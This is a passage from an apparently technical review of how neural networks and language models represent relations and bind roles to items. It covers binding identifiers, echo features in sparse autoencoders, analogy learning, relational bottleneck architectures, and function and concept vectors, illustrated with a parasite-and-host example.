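The formula with one matrix per role is an example of additive matrix binding, a term used in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024). To store the ordered pair (*x*, *y*), a network computes *Ax* + *By* with two different matrices. In the simplest case, *A* copies its input into the first two positions of a four-number list, and *B* copies its input into the last two. "The parasite depends on the host" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and the reverse becomes (0, 1, 1, 0), which are the two tables of the worked example read column by column. In a space with many dimensions, both slots can instead use all the units with little interference, because two random matrices of a suitable kind send their inputs to nearly perpendicular directions.

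Wattenberg and Viégas observe that attention heads do something similar, because a head multiplies the information it moves by a matrix before adding it at the new position. The match is inexact because each head's matrix can carry only a limited number of dimensions, and the outputs of different heads may overlap. Matrices can also encode nesting. If *M*₁ marks the first branch of a tree and *M*₂ the second, applying *M*₁ then *M*₂ generally gives a different result from applying *M*₂ then *M*₁, so each place in the tree has its own code.

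Another option is to multiply the two fillers together, as parasite ⊗ host, with no role vectors. This also preserves order, since host ⊗ parasite is a different table. According to Wattenberg and Viégas, the evidence that real networks use tensor schemes is mixed. They cite largely negative results for CLIP, a model of images and captions, and more encouraging ones for recurrent networks.

A transformer has less need to fit a fact into one vector, because it keeps a vector for every position in the text. It can store the parasite at one position, the host at another, and a reference that connects them. The reference could be a pointer, such as the position of the word "parasite" stored in the host's vector. Or it could be an identifier that the model attaches to both, like a customer number that appears in two database tables.

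### One concept, several features

Binding complicates the use of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary, and researchers hope each feature stands for one concept. Suppose the activations have the form *x* + *Ay*, where *x* and *y* are sums of a few concept vectors. If *A* is random, the vector *v* for "parasite" and the vector *Av* will be nearly perpendicular, so the autoencoder will probably give them separate features. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. With *m* concepts and two roles there would be 2*m* features, including one for the parasite as dependent and one for the parasite as provider, and nothing in the dictionary would connect those two.

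Zhang and McCoy built this kind of dictionary from their encoder, with 159 features: one for each of the 77 occupations as subject, one for each as object, and one for each verb. On average, it reproduced 96% of the variation in the activations. They also trained ordinary sparse autoencoders and scored how well each feature ranked sentences with a given word in a given role above all other sentences. The average score was between 73% and 98%, depending on the model. But this score doesn't show whether those features are echoes. A feature that responded equally to "actor" in either role would still score over 99% as a detector of "actor as subject", because only about one in 77 of the other sentences has an actor as its object.

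Multiplying fillers together is worse for the dictionary, because *m* concepts have *m*² possible products, most of them rare. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture", where each word may be common enough for an autoencoder to learn but the combination is too rare. They call what the autoencoder misses in this way "dark matter". Identifiers could also go unnoticed, because an identifier only has to differ from the others in the same text and may not correspond to anything recognisable.

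Echo features might also explain why the best direction for detecting a concept is sometimes a poor one for steering. If a layer multiplied the previous word's vector by a matrix *A* and added the result to the current word's vector, toxic language would have two directions, *v* for the current word and *Av* for the previous one. A probe trained on the last word of each prompt, which is usually harmless, would learn *Av*. But if the current word's toxicity has more effect on what the model writes next, subtracting *Av* would do little. Wattenberg and Viégas describe this as speculation, but add that finding a single matrix that maps many features to their duplicates would support the idea and help organize the dictionary.

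### How language models bind things in context

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave language models short texts saying, for instance, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then asked where Bob lives. They proposed that the model attaches one binding identifier to "Alice" and "France" and another to "Bob" and "Thailand". Each identifier is a vector that the model adds to the one for the name or the country:

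vector at "Thailand" = Thailand + identifier of the second pair

Addition is enough here because the names and countries are at different positions, so the model doesn't have to add Alice's vector to Bob's. To answer the question, the model looks for the country whose identifier matches Bob's.

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two identifiers by averaging over many texts, then used it to swap the identifiers on the two countries. Accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.00 on questions about the first person and from 1.00 to 0.03 on questions about the second. Swapping the identifiers on the names as well restored the original pairing, and accuracy returned to 0.97 and 0.99. Random vectors had almost no effect. Identifiers from one task also worked in others, although they found one question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

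A model needs more than a matching identifier to represent an asymmetric relation. The identifier records that a particular parasite and host go together, but not which depends on the other. Feng and Steinhardt used separate identifier vectors for names and countries, and such a difference could encode the role. Their task could not test this, because the person was always the resident and the country was always the place of residence.

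Later studies, reviewed in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), found that identifiers follow order, so the first group of things in a text gets the first identifier and the second group gets the second. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls the reliance on content-independent ordering a common finding. Feng and Steinhardt also found that moving the stored vectors to each other's positions hardly changed the answers. That result is consistent with identifiers following order if the model assigns an identifier as it reads the text and afterwards uses only the identifier.

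A model can apparently also keep track of a rearrangement by changing identifiers alone. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) considers texts in which boxes hold objects and two boxes then swap contents. It proposes that the model leaves its original record of both boxes unchanged and, when asked about one of them, converts that box's identifier into the identifier of the box it swapped with.

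So far this looks like a clean separation, with identifiers for the structure and ordinary word vectors for the content. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that it holds up only in short lists. They studied nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea". The model has to say what Tim loves. Just before it retrieves the answer, they replace the activation at the last word with one from another text, in which the question was about Ann, Ann was second in the list, and the answer was pie. There are three informative outcomes:

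- "jam", the second item in the original list, if the activation carries a position
- "ale", which Ann loves in the original list, if it carries the name in the question
- "pie", if it carries a pointer to the answer itself

The models used all three signals: position, the name and the pointer. In lists of 20 pairs or triples, position determined the answer near the beginning and the end, but accounted for only about 20% of responses in the middle. There the positional signal spread over neighbouring groups, and the sharper signals from the name and the pointer compensated. For one model and task, a formula that combined the three signals matched the model's output probabilities with an average similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, worse than treating all the answers as equally likely (0.50).

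The pointer is useful because a language model's attention reaches only backwards. In "Tim loves tea", the position of "tea" can take in information about Tim, but not the reverse. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore cannot look for a "Tim" already marked with tea, and needs another way to find the name. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the pointer mattered most when the answer came first in its group, and the name in the question mattered most when the answer came last.

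Unlike position, a name in a question or a pointer to a particular word depends on content. In a long text, a model's record of which things go together therefore consists partly of the words themselves.

Training can also leave a network with no separate representation of roles. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on patterns of arbitrary symbols. Each problem showed one complete example, in which the third symbol repeated either the first or the second, and the network had to finish another example in the same way. Li and Webb averaged the activations at the third symbol for each pattern. On new problems, they subtracted one pattern's average, added the other's, and counted how often the network's answer switched to the other pattern.

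When every symbol could appear in either role during training, the answer switched 98% of the time. When each symbol appeared in only one role, the answer almost never switched, even though those networks solved ordinary test problems just as well. They could solve those problems by learning which symbols usually filled which role. Networks trained this way with a vocabulary of 100 symbols failed when Li and Webb reversed the symbols' roles, though networks with larger vocabularies handled the reversal. Removing particular features of the transformer design made little difference, and restricting each symbol to one role had the same effect in a plain multi-layer perceptron.

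Ordinary text about parasites resembles the condition where each symbol has one role. Parasites are nearly always the dependents and hosts are nearly always the providers, so a network can answer most questions about them from the words alone.

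## What makes a network reuse one structure across two domains?

Networks sometimes represent matching items from two domains alike, even though a network that can answer questions about parasites from the words alone has no obvious reason to treat them like subsidiaries. In an early demonstration, *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network on two family trees, one with twelve English people and one with twelve Italians. The trees had the same shape, so everyone had a counterpart in the other family, but no person appeared in both.

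The network received a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", and had to switch on the output units for the right people. Each person had a separate input unit, so the inputs didn't encode any similarities between people. These 24 inputs fed into a layer of only six units. The trees contained 104 facts, using twelve relationships. Hinton trained the network on 100 facts and tested it on the other four, in two runs with different random starting weights. The network got all four right in one run and three in the other.

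After training, one of the six units mostly distinguished the English from the Italians, and most of the others did not encode nationality. One of these encoded a person's generation and another the branch of the family, although the inputs specified neither. An English person and the Italian counterpart therefore produced very similar activations. None of the six units encoded sex. Hinton's explanation is that this information wasn't useful, because a word like "aunt" determines the sex of the answer whoever the question is about.

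This looks like a division into content (nationality) and structure (generation and branch). But there were only four test facts, and the network might have inferred a missing English fact from other English facts. On every test fact, the network also slightly activated the right answer's counterpart in the other family, which is better evidence of reuse. The two domains also overlapped, since both families used the same twelve relationship inputs.

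### Why reuse is optional

A linear network, which only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, gains nothing by sharing structure between two domains that have no inputs or outputs in common. Suppose the same matrix *A* turns inputs into correct outputs in both domains. The matrix for the two domains together, *M*, is then block-diagonal, with rows (*A*, 0) and (0, *A*).

The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of modes. Each mode has an input pattern *v*, an output pattern *u* and a strength *s*, the singular value. It contributes *s* times the table *uv*ᵀ, in which every number in *u* multiplies every number in *v*. For each mode of *A*, the joint matrix *M* has two modes of strength *s*, one per domain:

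- input (*v*, 0) and output (*u*, 0)
- input (0, *v*) and output (0, *u*)

Because the two strengths are equal, a different pair of modes gives exactly the same total:

- a shared mode, with input (*v*, *v*)/√2 and output (*u*, *u*)/√2
- a contrast, with input (*v*, −*v*)/√2 and output (*u*, −*u*)/√2

If we leave out the factor *s*, the shared mode puts *uv*ᵀ/2 in all four blocks of the matrix. The contrast puts *uv*ᵀ/2 in the two diagonal blocks and −*uv*ᵀ/2 in the other two. Adding the two modes gives *uv*ᵀ in each diagonal block and zero in the others, the same matrix that the first pair of modes gives.

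The smallest example has one input per domain. Given "parasite", the network should output "host", and given "subsidiary", it should output "parent company". It could use one hidden unit for each fact. Alternatively, its first hidden unit could be 1 for both inputs, and its second could be 1 for "parasite" and −1 for "subsidiary". Half the sum of the two units then gives the "host" output, which is 1 for "parasite" and 0 for "subsidiary". Half their difference gives the "parent company" output, which is 0 for "parasite" and 1 for "subsidiary".

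In the second version, the first unit represents being a dependent and the second represents the topic, much like the division in Hinton's network. But both versions use two units and make no errors, so fitting the data does not determine which one the network learns. Extra linear layers do not settle this, because a single matrix can compute whatever a stack of them computes. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) shows that they do change how learning unfolds. The network's starting weights and the course of its training determine which version, or which mixture of the two, it learns.

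### How a shared pattern appears, and when it lasts

Lampinen, Hsu and McClelland (2017), in *Analogies Emerge from Learning Dynamics in Neural Networks*, followed small networks through training on a task of this kind. It had four inputs and six outputs, split evenly between two domains. They used Latin and Greek letters, but the same pattern of ones and zeros fits the running example:

- the parasite switches on "organism" and "takes nutrients"
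- the host switches on "organism" and "supplies nutrients"
- the subsidiary switches on "company" and "takes capital"
- the parent company switches on "company" and "supplies capital"

The networks first learned how often each output is on, then which outputs belong to which domain, and only then the differences within a domain. Just before the last stage, a network given the parasite as input produces 1 for "organism" and 0.5 each for "takes nutrients" and "supplies nutrients". Suppose one hidden unit's random starting weights make it respond positively to the two dependents and negatively to the two providers. Training raises its weights to both "takes" outputs and lowers its weights to both "supplies" outputs.

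After a few such steps, the parasite might produce 0.6 for "takes nutrients" and 0.4 for "supplies nutrients", but also 0.1 for "takes capital" and −0.1 for "supplies capital", which should both be 0. Even with these mistakes, sharing has reduced the total squared error for the parasite from 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 to 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.34. Sharing therefore helps at this stage, even in a linear network. But a linear network has to remove the mistakes about capital to reach zero error, and Lampinen and colleagues found that the shared pattern quickly faded.

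It usually lasted when they added a rectifier to the outputs, which replaces negative values with zero. The network can then let the mistakes stand, as long as it pushes them below zero. Let *d* be 1 for biology and −1 for business, and let *e* be 1 for dependents and −1 for providers. Then

"organism" = max(0, *d*)

"takes nutrients" = max(0, (*d* + *e*)/2)

"supplies nutrients" = max(0, (*d* − *e*)/2)

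The three business outputs are the same with the sign of *d* reversed. The value of (*d* + *e*)/2 is 1 for the parasite, 0 for the host and the subsidiary, and −1 for the parent company, which the rectifier turns into 0. Two hidden units are therefore enough, whereas a linear network needs at least three. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed both counts in simulations. With four hidden units, the network still developed shared structure in about 75% of runs.

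A network that reuses one structure across two domains may match the wrong items. If the subsidiary and the parent company swap places, along with their outputs, the task stays the same. A network can therefore pair the parasite with the parent company, and Lampinen and colleagues report that theirs could settle on either pairing. They also repeated Hinton's experiment with separate relationship inputs for the two families, such as "uncle" and "zio". All 100 runs developed at least three modes that matched the two families significantly, either in the intended way or as a mirror image with the sexes swapped. The networks seemed to learn parts of both matchings. A partial match to the wrong counterparts may do no harm in a symmetrical family tree, but in the running example it would confuse dependents with providers.

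### When both domains use the same relation words

Text gives a network more help than this, because the same relation words occur in different domains. For example, "depends on" is used with both parasites and subsidiaries. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which two domains share relation words but no entities. They gave every ordered pair of entities in one domain a random relation, then copied the relations onto the second domain. If entity 1 has relation 17 to entity 2, then entity 1's counterpart also has relation 17 to entity 2's counterpart.

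The training data contained three kinds of fact. Simple facts consisted of an entity, a relation and the entity that relation led to. Two-step facts contained an entity and two relations in a row, and the model had to find the entity they led to. Cross-domain facts paired an entity with its counterpart, using a special symbol between them that meant roughly "corresponds to". Minegishi and colleagues held back a tenth of the two-step facts and a tenth of the cross-domain facts for testing.

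The model, a transformer with one layer and one attention head, learned in three stages. It first memorised the training facts, then could complete unfamiliar two-step facts, and finally found counterparts it had not been taught. The standard version tests this last ability on only one fact, repeated over three random seeds, because ten entities in each domain give only ten cross-domain facts and the model trains on nine of them. The result also held in versions with 100 entities divided among two, four or five domains.

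Before the model could find the missing counterparts, the vectors it used for counterparts had moved closer together. Minegishi and colleagues measured this by adding up the squared distances between them, a quantity called Dirichlet energy. (The measure also depends on the lengths of the vectors, so a change in it does not always mean a change in arrangement.) The model's attention from the "corresponds to" symbol to the entity also increased early. To find a counterpart, the model then added a constant vector:

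counterpart ≈ entity + *f*

where *f* is the vector for the "corresponds to" symbol. In the running example, the subsidiary would be the parasite plus *f*, and the parent company would be the host plus *f*. It follows that the difference between parasite and host equals the difference between subsidiary and parent, so the four vectors form the parallelogram of a code without interaction. Here ordinary training produced that arrangement, with no term in the objective asking for it.

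Models learned to find missing counterparts only under some conditions. A little weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, made the ability appear sooner, but strong weight decay prevented it while leaving two-step reasoning intact. Models with vectors of 64 numbers almost never learned to find missing counterparts. Those with 128 or 256 often did, and with 512 it became harder again. Deeper models also did worse until Minegishi and colleagues adjusted the learning rate, so some of these failures may be due more to the training settings than to the models. The ability also failed to appear when they removed too many of the simple facts or held back 90% of the cross-domain ones.

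The model's ability to find missing counterparts depended heavily on the number of relations. With 100 relations, it never learned to find them. With 1,000, it learned but later lost the ability as the vectors for counterparts drifted apart again. The standard version had 10,000. Ten entities form only 90 ordered pairs, so with 10,000 relations to choose from, nearly every pair in a domain has a relation that no other pair there has. So if a pair in each domain has the same relation, the two pairs almost certainly correspond.

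"Depends on" is at the opposite extreme, since it holds between too many pairs of things to identify any of them. A network would match parasites with subsidiaries more easily if the texts about them shared many narrower relations, such as "cannot survive without" or "drains". The task also makes reuse easier because every entity appears as both the first and the second member of a relation, whereas parasites are almost always dependents. Li and Webb's networks formed separate representations of roles only when symbols appeared in more than one role.

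Minegishi and colleagues looked for the same signs in pretrained Gemma 2 models. A typical prompt states that item 1 has relation a to item 2 and relation b to item 3, while item 6 has relation a to item 4 and relation b to item 7. Given that item 1 corresponds to item 6, the right answer is that item 3 corresponds to item 7. The smaller model gave this answer a probability of 0.74. In the later layers, the vectors for corresponding items moved closer together as the right answer became more probable. Llama models showed a similar trend, and so did the larger Gemma model on 868 analogy questions in ordinary language.

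But the behaviour was fragile. When the researchers removed the brackets and letters that marked each number as an item, the probability of the right answer fell to 0.09. They acknowledge that most of their evidence about the mechanism is correlational. Patching the aligned vectors would be a stronger test of whether the models use them.

### Learning the similarity first

A shared output can lead a network to represent two items similarly even if they share no relation words. Suppose a linear network must produce "fails without support" for both the parasite and the subsidiary. The matrix it must learn is a single row, (1, 1), and the only mode with nonzero strength has the input pattern (1, 1)/√2. The contrast between the two inputs has zero strength. This leaves no choice between separate and shared modes, so a network with small starting weights will learn nearly the same representation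 for both items.

Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, proved a version of this for a simplified transformer and asked whether the order of training matters. In one example, a model learns that chairs are for resting, that sofas are for resting and that sofas are furniture. They then test whether it classifies a chair as furniture. Training the simplified transformer on all three facts together makes the vectors for chair and sofa almost parallel, so whatever it learns about sofas carries over to chairs. The same happens if it first learns that both are for resting and then that sofas are furniture.

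The transfer fails if the model learns last that sofas are for resting. In the first phase, it learns that chairs are for resting and that sofas are furniture. The two items then have no output in common, and their vectors end up almost perpendicular. The model can later learn the remaining fact using the existing sofa vector, without moving it closer to the chair vector. The finished model fits all three facts but fails to infer that chairs are furniture.

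The proof makes this failure more likely than it need be, because it freezes the attention part of the model after the first phase, and with it the vectors that would have to move. But Xu and colleagues got almost the same result from GPT-2 without freezing anything. With the similarity last, it answered only 0.7% of test questions correctly, compared with 100% for the other two orders. In pretrained models that they trained further on facts in ordinary language, the effect was weaker but still large:

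| Model | All facts together | Category last | Similarity last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84% | 75% | 34% |

A pretrained model presumably encodes some similarity between chairs and sofas before the experiment, which may be why the last column is not closer to zero. In the largest model, the similarity between whole activation vectors barely differed across orders. The expected ranking appeared only when Xu and colleagues restricted the comparison to the most active fifth of the MLP units.

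Chairs and sofas share an attribute, so Gentner's theory would class the comparison as similarity rather than analogy. Xu and colleagues reply that their definition also covers analogies between relations if one treats an ordered pair as a single item. Then (parasite, host) and (subsidiary, parent company) share the property that the first member depends on the second. But this assumes the network already represents the ordered pair, which again requires solving the binding problem.

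### Questions that require the relation

A developer can also choose training questions that a network cannot answer without the relation. Hill, Santoro and colleagues tried this with pictures in *Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure* (2019). Each question showed three panels that followed one of four rules in one domain. For instance, the number of shapes might increase from panel to panel. Two more panels started a sequence in another domain, such as line colour, and the network had to choose which of four candidate panels continued it by the same rule.

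In normal training, the three wrong candidates had random values from the right domain. In contrastive training, each wrong candidate completed the second sequence according to some other rule. All four answers then fit the second sequence, and only the first sequence shows which one is right. A comparable question about the subsidiary would offer one company it depends on, one it competes with and one it supplies. The network would have to infer the relation from the parasite and its host.

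Hill and colleagues tested both versions on pairs of domains that had appeared separately in training but never together. On the harder kind of question, where every candidate answer follows some rule, the network got 83% correct after contrastive training and 58% after normal training. When one of the two domains was completely new, the figures were roughly 80% and 60%. Contrastive training also improved the results of three other network designs on a mix of both kinds of question.

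In a further experiment, Hill and colleagues hid the first sequence, which should make the rule impossible to know. A network with normal training still reached 97% accuracy, so it must have picked the answer using some regularity in the candidates. A network with contrastive training reached 32%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. High accuracy on analogy questions is therefore weak evidence of analogy unless someone has checked that the network's answers depend on the first half of the question.

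The internal evidence is less striking. After contrastive training, the average distance between groups of activations for different rules was 5.2, compared with 4.4 after normal training. For different domains, it was 1.8, compared with 2.0. Both changes are in the expected direction, but they are small compared with the standard deviations, which were around 2. In its basic form, the method also requires the developer to know which relations the wrong answers should follow. Hill and colleagues partly avoided this by training a second model to propose the wrong answers.

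### Networks that pass on only relations

Other researchers build the separation into the network, so that it does not depend on what training happens to produce. Webb and colleagues call such a design a relational bottleneck, because the later layers receive only information about relations between objects. One of the simplest examples is CoRelNet, which Kerg, Mittal and colleagues introduced in *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks* (2022). It works in four steps:

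1. An encoder φ turns each object, such as a picture of a shape, into a vector.
2. The network takes the inner product of every pair of vectors and puts the results in a table.
3. It converts each row of the table into shares that add up to one.
4. A small network receives the table and produces the answer. The vectors themselves go no further.

Suppose the task is to recognise sequences whose first and third objects are the same. If a triangle has the vector (1, 0) and a circle has (0, 1), then the sequence triangle, circle, triangle produces a table of inner products with rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Square, star, square produces the same table if the encoder also gives squares and stars perpendicular vectors of length one. The network's last step receives only this table, so it cannot memorise anything about triangles. Kerg and colleagues found that this simple network generalised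 to unfamiliar objects better than earlier designs on a series of such tasks. However, the encoder still has to tell the unfamiliar objects apart, which it learns to do from familiar ones.

CoRelNet has trouble with "depends on" because it has only one encoder, so its inner products are the same in either order. The only other clue in the table is the diagonal, which reflects the length of each vector and can reveal the order if the lengths differ. But a vector's length is a property of one object alone, so it would encode that parasites are typical dependents, not that this parasite depends on this host.

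PrediNet, an earlier design that Shanahan, Nikiforou and colleagues described in *An Explicitly Relational Neural Network Architecture* (2020), compares two objects by reducing each to a number in the same way and subtracting one number from the other. Swapping the objects changes the sign of the result. This suits "is larger than" but suits "depends on" less well, because two things can depend on each other, as the fig and its wasp do, and a single difference cannot be positive in both directions.

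With separate maps for queries and keys, *Q* and *K*, the score for *x* depending on *y* becomes

*r*(*x*, *y*) = (*Qx*) · (*Ky*)

Let the parasite's vector be (1, 0) and the host's be (0, 1). If *Q* selects the first number of a vector and *K* the second, then *r*(parasite, host) = 1 × 1 = 1 and *r*(host, parasite) = 0 × 0 = 0. If the encoder gives a subsidiary the same vector as the parasite and its parent company the same vector as the host, the two companies get the same scores.

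The Abstractor, from *Abstractors and Relational Cross-Attention* (Altabaa, Webb and colleagues, 2023), builds a bottleneck out of scores like these. It computes queries and keys from the objects, as an ordinary attention head does. But it replaces the values, which would normally carry information about the objects, with learned vectors called symbols that do not depend on the objects. With the parasite in first place and the host in second, the parasite's scores are 0 for itself and 1 for the host. The usual conversion turns these into shares of about 0.27 and 0.73, so the output at the parasite's position is

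0.27 × symbol 1 + 0.73 × symbol 2

The host's scores are both zero, so its output is an even mixture of the two symbols. A subsidiary and its parent would produce the same pair of outputs. If the provider came first, the outputs would differ, so they preserve the order of dependence.

Altabaa and colleagues found that the Abstractor needed far fewer training examples than a standard transformer on sequence tasks that depend only on relations, such as sorting objects by an order the network has to learn.

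Using separate maps *Q* and *K* allows a network to represent asymmetric relations but doesn't ensure that they are abstract. If the objects' vectors are linearly independent, *Q* and *K* can be chosen to reproduce any table of scores, including one that lists case by case which object depends on which. A score can also encode a property of one object instead of a relation between two. If every object's vector contains the same constant, *K* can extract that constant while *Q* extracts whether the object is a parasite, so *r*(*x*, *y*) depends only on whether *x* is a parasite. A bottleneck limits what information can pass through, but the training data still determines which of that information the network passes.

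The bottleneck also discards information that many tasks need. CoRelNet can infer from the table alone that the first object depends on the second, but not that the second is a bank or how much capital the first will need. For tasks such as mathematical problems, Altabaa and colleagues therefore had the last part of their network use both an ordinary transformer encoder and the Abstractor, and still reported improvements over a standard transformer.

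Altabaa and Lafferty (2024), in *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures*, put both relational and sensory information into every layer. Some attention heads in their dual-attention transformer are ordinary and move information about objects. The others send a list of relation scores, together with a symbol for the object at the other end of the relation. Altabaa and Lafferty report that the design used data and parameters more efficiently than a standard transformer on tasks including language modelling and image recognition.

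The tradeoff is that this design, unlike a strict bottleneck, doesn't guarantee that relational structure stays separate from content. Each layer adds the output of both kinds of head to the same vector, so from the second layer onwards the relational heads compute their scores from a mixture of structure and content.

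## Do language models hold a relation apart from its wording, and do they use it?

The language models that most people use have no relational bottleneck, yet they can pick up a relation from a few examples in a prompt, which is called in-context learning. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model continues with "dirty", although nothing in the prompt mentions opposites. The model has to infer the relation from the first two pairs and apply it to the third word. If the activations hold the inferred relation, researchers can extract it, check whether it stays the same when the wording changes, and check whether the model's answer depends on it.

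### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted such a representation in four steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, such as finding opposites, and average each attention head's output at the last position.
2. Patch one head's average into prompts with the answers shuffled, such as "hot → small, big → cold", and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
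3. Repeat this for every head over many tasks, keep the heads with the largest average effect, and add up their averages for the task. The sum is the task's function vector.
4. Add the function vector to the activation at one layer while the model reads a prompt with no examples.

About ten attention heads are typically enough to form a function vector. With the vector for opposites, a model given only "fast:" answers "slow". In *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-Tuned Function Vectors*, Kang, Wu and Lu (2026) repeated the experiment on six relations with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. Without examples, GPT-J gave the right word 5.1% of the time, and adding function vectors raised this to 42.3%.

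Todd and colleagues had good reason to hypothesise that these heads carry information that identifies the task. The same few heads had strong effects on many tasks, and Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, later scored heads by their average effect over 37 tasks. The heads mostly attended to the answers in the examples, where the relation becomes apparent. The vectors also worked in differently formatted prompts and in ordinary text. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) applies the same method to relations between objects in pictures.

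Averaging over many word pairs does not fully strip out the vocabulary, because it removes only what varies between prompts. A function vector for dependence taken from "tapeworm → pig, flea → dog, tick → deer" would keep everything those pairs have in common, including biology. In the crossed design, this vector estimates a whole cell, μ + α + β + γ, not just the structure effect α. Finding how much of it is structure requires comparing it with a vector from another cell.

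### The same relation in different formats

Opiełka and colleagues made this comparison across their three formats (open-ended English, open-ended in another language, and multiple choice). The seven relations were opposites, causes, synonyms, categories, translation, past tenses and plurals. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 at 7 and 72 billion.

The function vectors grouped the prompts mainly by format. In the larger Llama model, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even when the relations differed. Vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts.

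Opiełka and colleagues infer that no format-independent representation of the relation is linearly accessible in these heads, which seems too strong. Suppose each vector is the sum of a shared part for "opposite", of length 1, and a format-specific part, of length 5, with all the parts at right angles. The cosine between vectors from two different formats is then 1/26, or about 0.04, but a probe could still read the shared part from both. Their patching across formats also suggests that the formats share something. When they inserted averages from multiple-choice prompts into corrupted open-ended English prompts, the most effective head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23 on average. In the other direction, the best head raised it by only 0.02.

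They then looked for heads that were less sensitive to format, using similarity analysis to pick those whose outputs best grouped prompts by relation. They called the sum of these outputs a concept vector. Concept vectors grouped by relation across formats, although vectors from the same type of question still resembled one another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.55. This grouping is partly a result of how the heads were chosen, so steering is a better test.

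The steering prompts mixed examples of one relation, such as opposites, with examples of English-to-French translation, so that either task could apply to the last word. When that word was "salty", the larger Llama model without steering gave a 49% probability to the beginning of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table lists the words or pieces of words that gained the most probability, in percentage points, when Opiełka and colleagues added a vector for "opposite".

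| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" begin French words for "sweet", so the French function vector carried the language as well as the relation, while the concept vector apparently did not carry the language. In another experiment with Spanish prompts, concept vectors from English examples pushed the model towards Spanish opposites, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive). The vector seems to have supplied the relation, while the prompt supplied the language.

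"Salty" is one example, and the researchers had tuned the steering strength on opposites. Across relations and models, the function vectors usually had the larger effect when their source format matched the prompt, but they often lost it in other formats. The concept vectors had smaller effects that depended less on the source format. They did almost nothing in prompts without examples. They could strengthen a relation the prompt already suggested, but not introduce one.

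These results count against the simplest account of in-context learning, in which the model forms one representation of the relation that doesn't depend on format and computes every answer from it. The evidence for two separate mechanisms is weaker. The five most causal heads don't overlap with the five that best group prompts by relation, but this proves little, because two unrelated lists of five from Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads would almost never overlap either. The top 100 heads of each kind in that model had 28 in common, compared with about 10 expected by chance.

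Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept-vector heads may detect the relation while the function-vector heads carry it out, or that the concept-vector heads may be a backup that ordinary answers do not need. Their experiments do not decide between these explanations. The researchers looked for heads that represented all seven relations at once, so they may have missed heads devoted to a single relation. The formats they tested vary in language and layout but not in subject matter. A comparable test for the running example would take a vector from pairs of parasites and hosts and use it to steer answers about companies.

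### Carrying a relation between domains

Kang and colleagues came closer to such a test. They first fine-tuned the function vectors while keeping the language model's weights fixed, in some cases using as few as ten word pairs per relation. With the fine-tuned vectors, GPT-J's accuracy on the six relations rose from 42.3% to 75.2%. In one of two comparisons, the vectors also raised the correlation between the model's activations and human judgements of which word pairs have similar relations, from 0.67 with the original vectors to 0.83. In the other comparison, the correlation hardly changed.

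They then combined the vectors to solve analogies such as "blindness is to sight as poverty is to what?" For each of 118 relations, they inserted its vector and measured how probable "sight" became after "blindness". They converted these probabilities into weights with an additional map trained on 2,430 other analogies, then took the weighted sum of the 118 vectors. They inserted this sum while the model predicted what follows "poverty". On 40 analogies between distant domains, the right answer was among Llama 3.1 8B's top five guesses 57.5% of the time without the summed vector and about 74% with it. On analogies within one domain, the vectors made little difference.

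The improvement amounts to only six or seven problems, but the relation came from one domain and helped in another, so the combined vector must have carried more than the vocabulary of the first pair. The result does not establish that the model normally uses such a vector, because training finds numbers that produce the right words when inserted, whether or not the model ever computes them itself.

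### Swapping the relation, the word and the language

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried to change only the relation. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. They traced how it reached its answer using a replacement model, in which a second network built from sparse features replaces the MLP blocks. Many features were common to all three languages, including some for "small" and some for finding an opposite, while others depended on the language of the prompt.

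They then intervened on three parts of the computation one at a time:

- replacing the features for opposites with features for synonyms led to a word similar to "small"
- replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" led to a word for "cold"
- replacing the language features changed the language of the answer

Each swap left the other two parts working, which is better evidence of separation than a single successful steering vector would be. This may also explain why function vectors seem so dependent on format. A function vector sums the full outputs of its attention heads, so it may combine an operation and an output language that a dictionary of features can represent separately.

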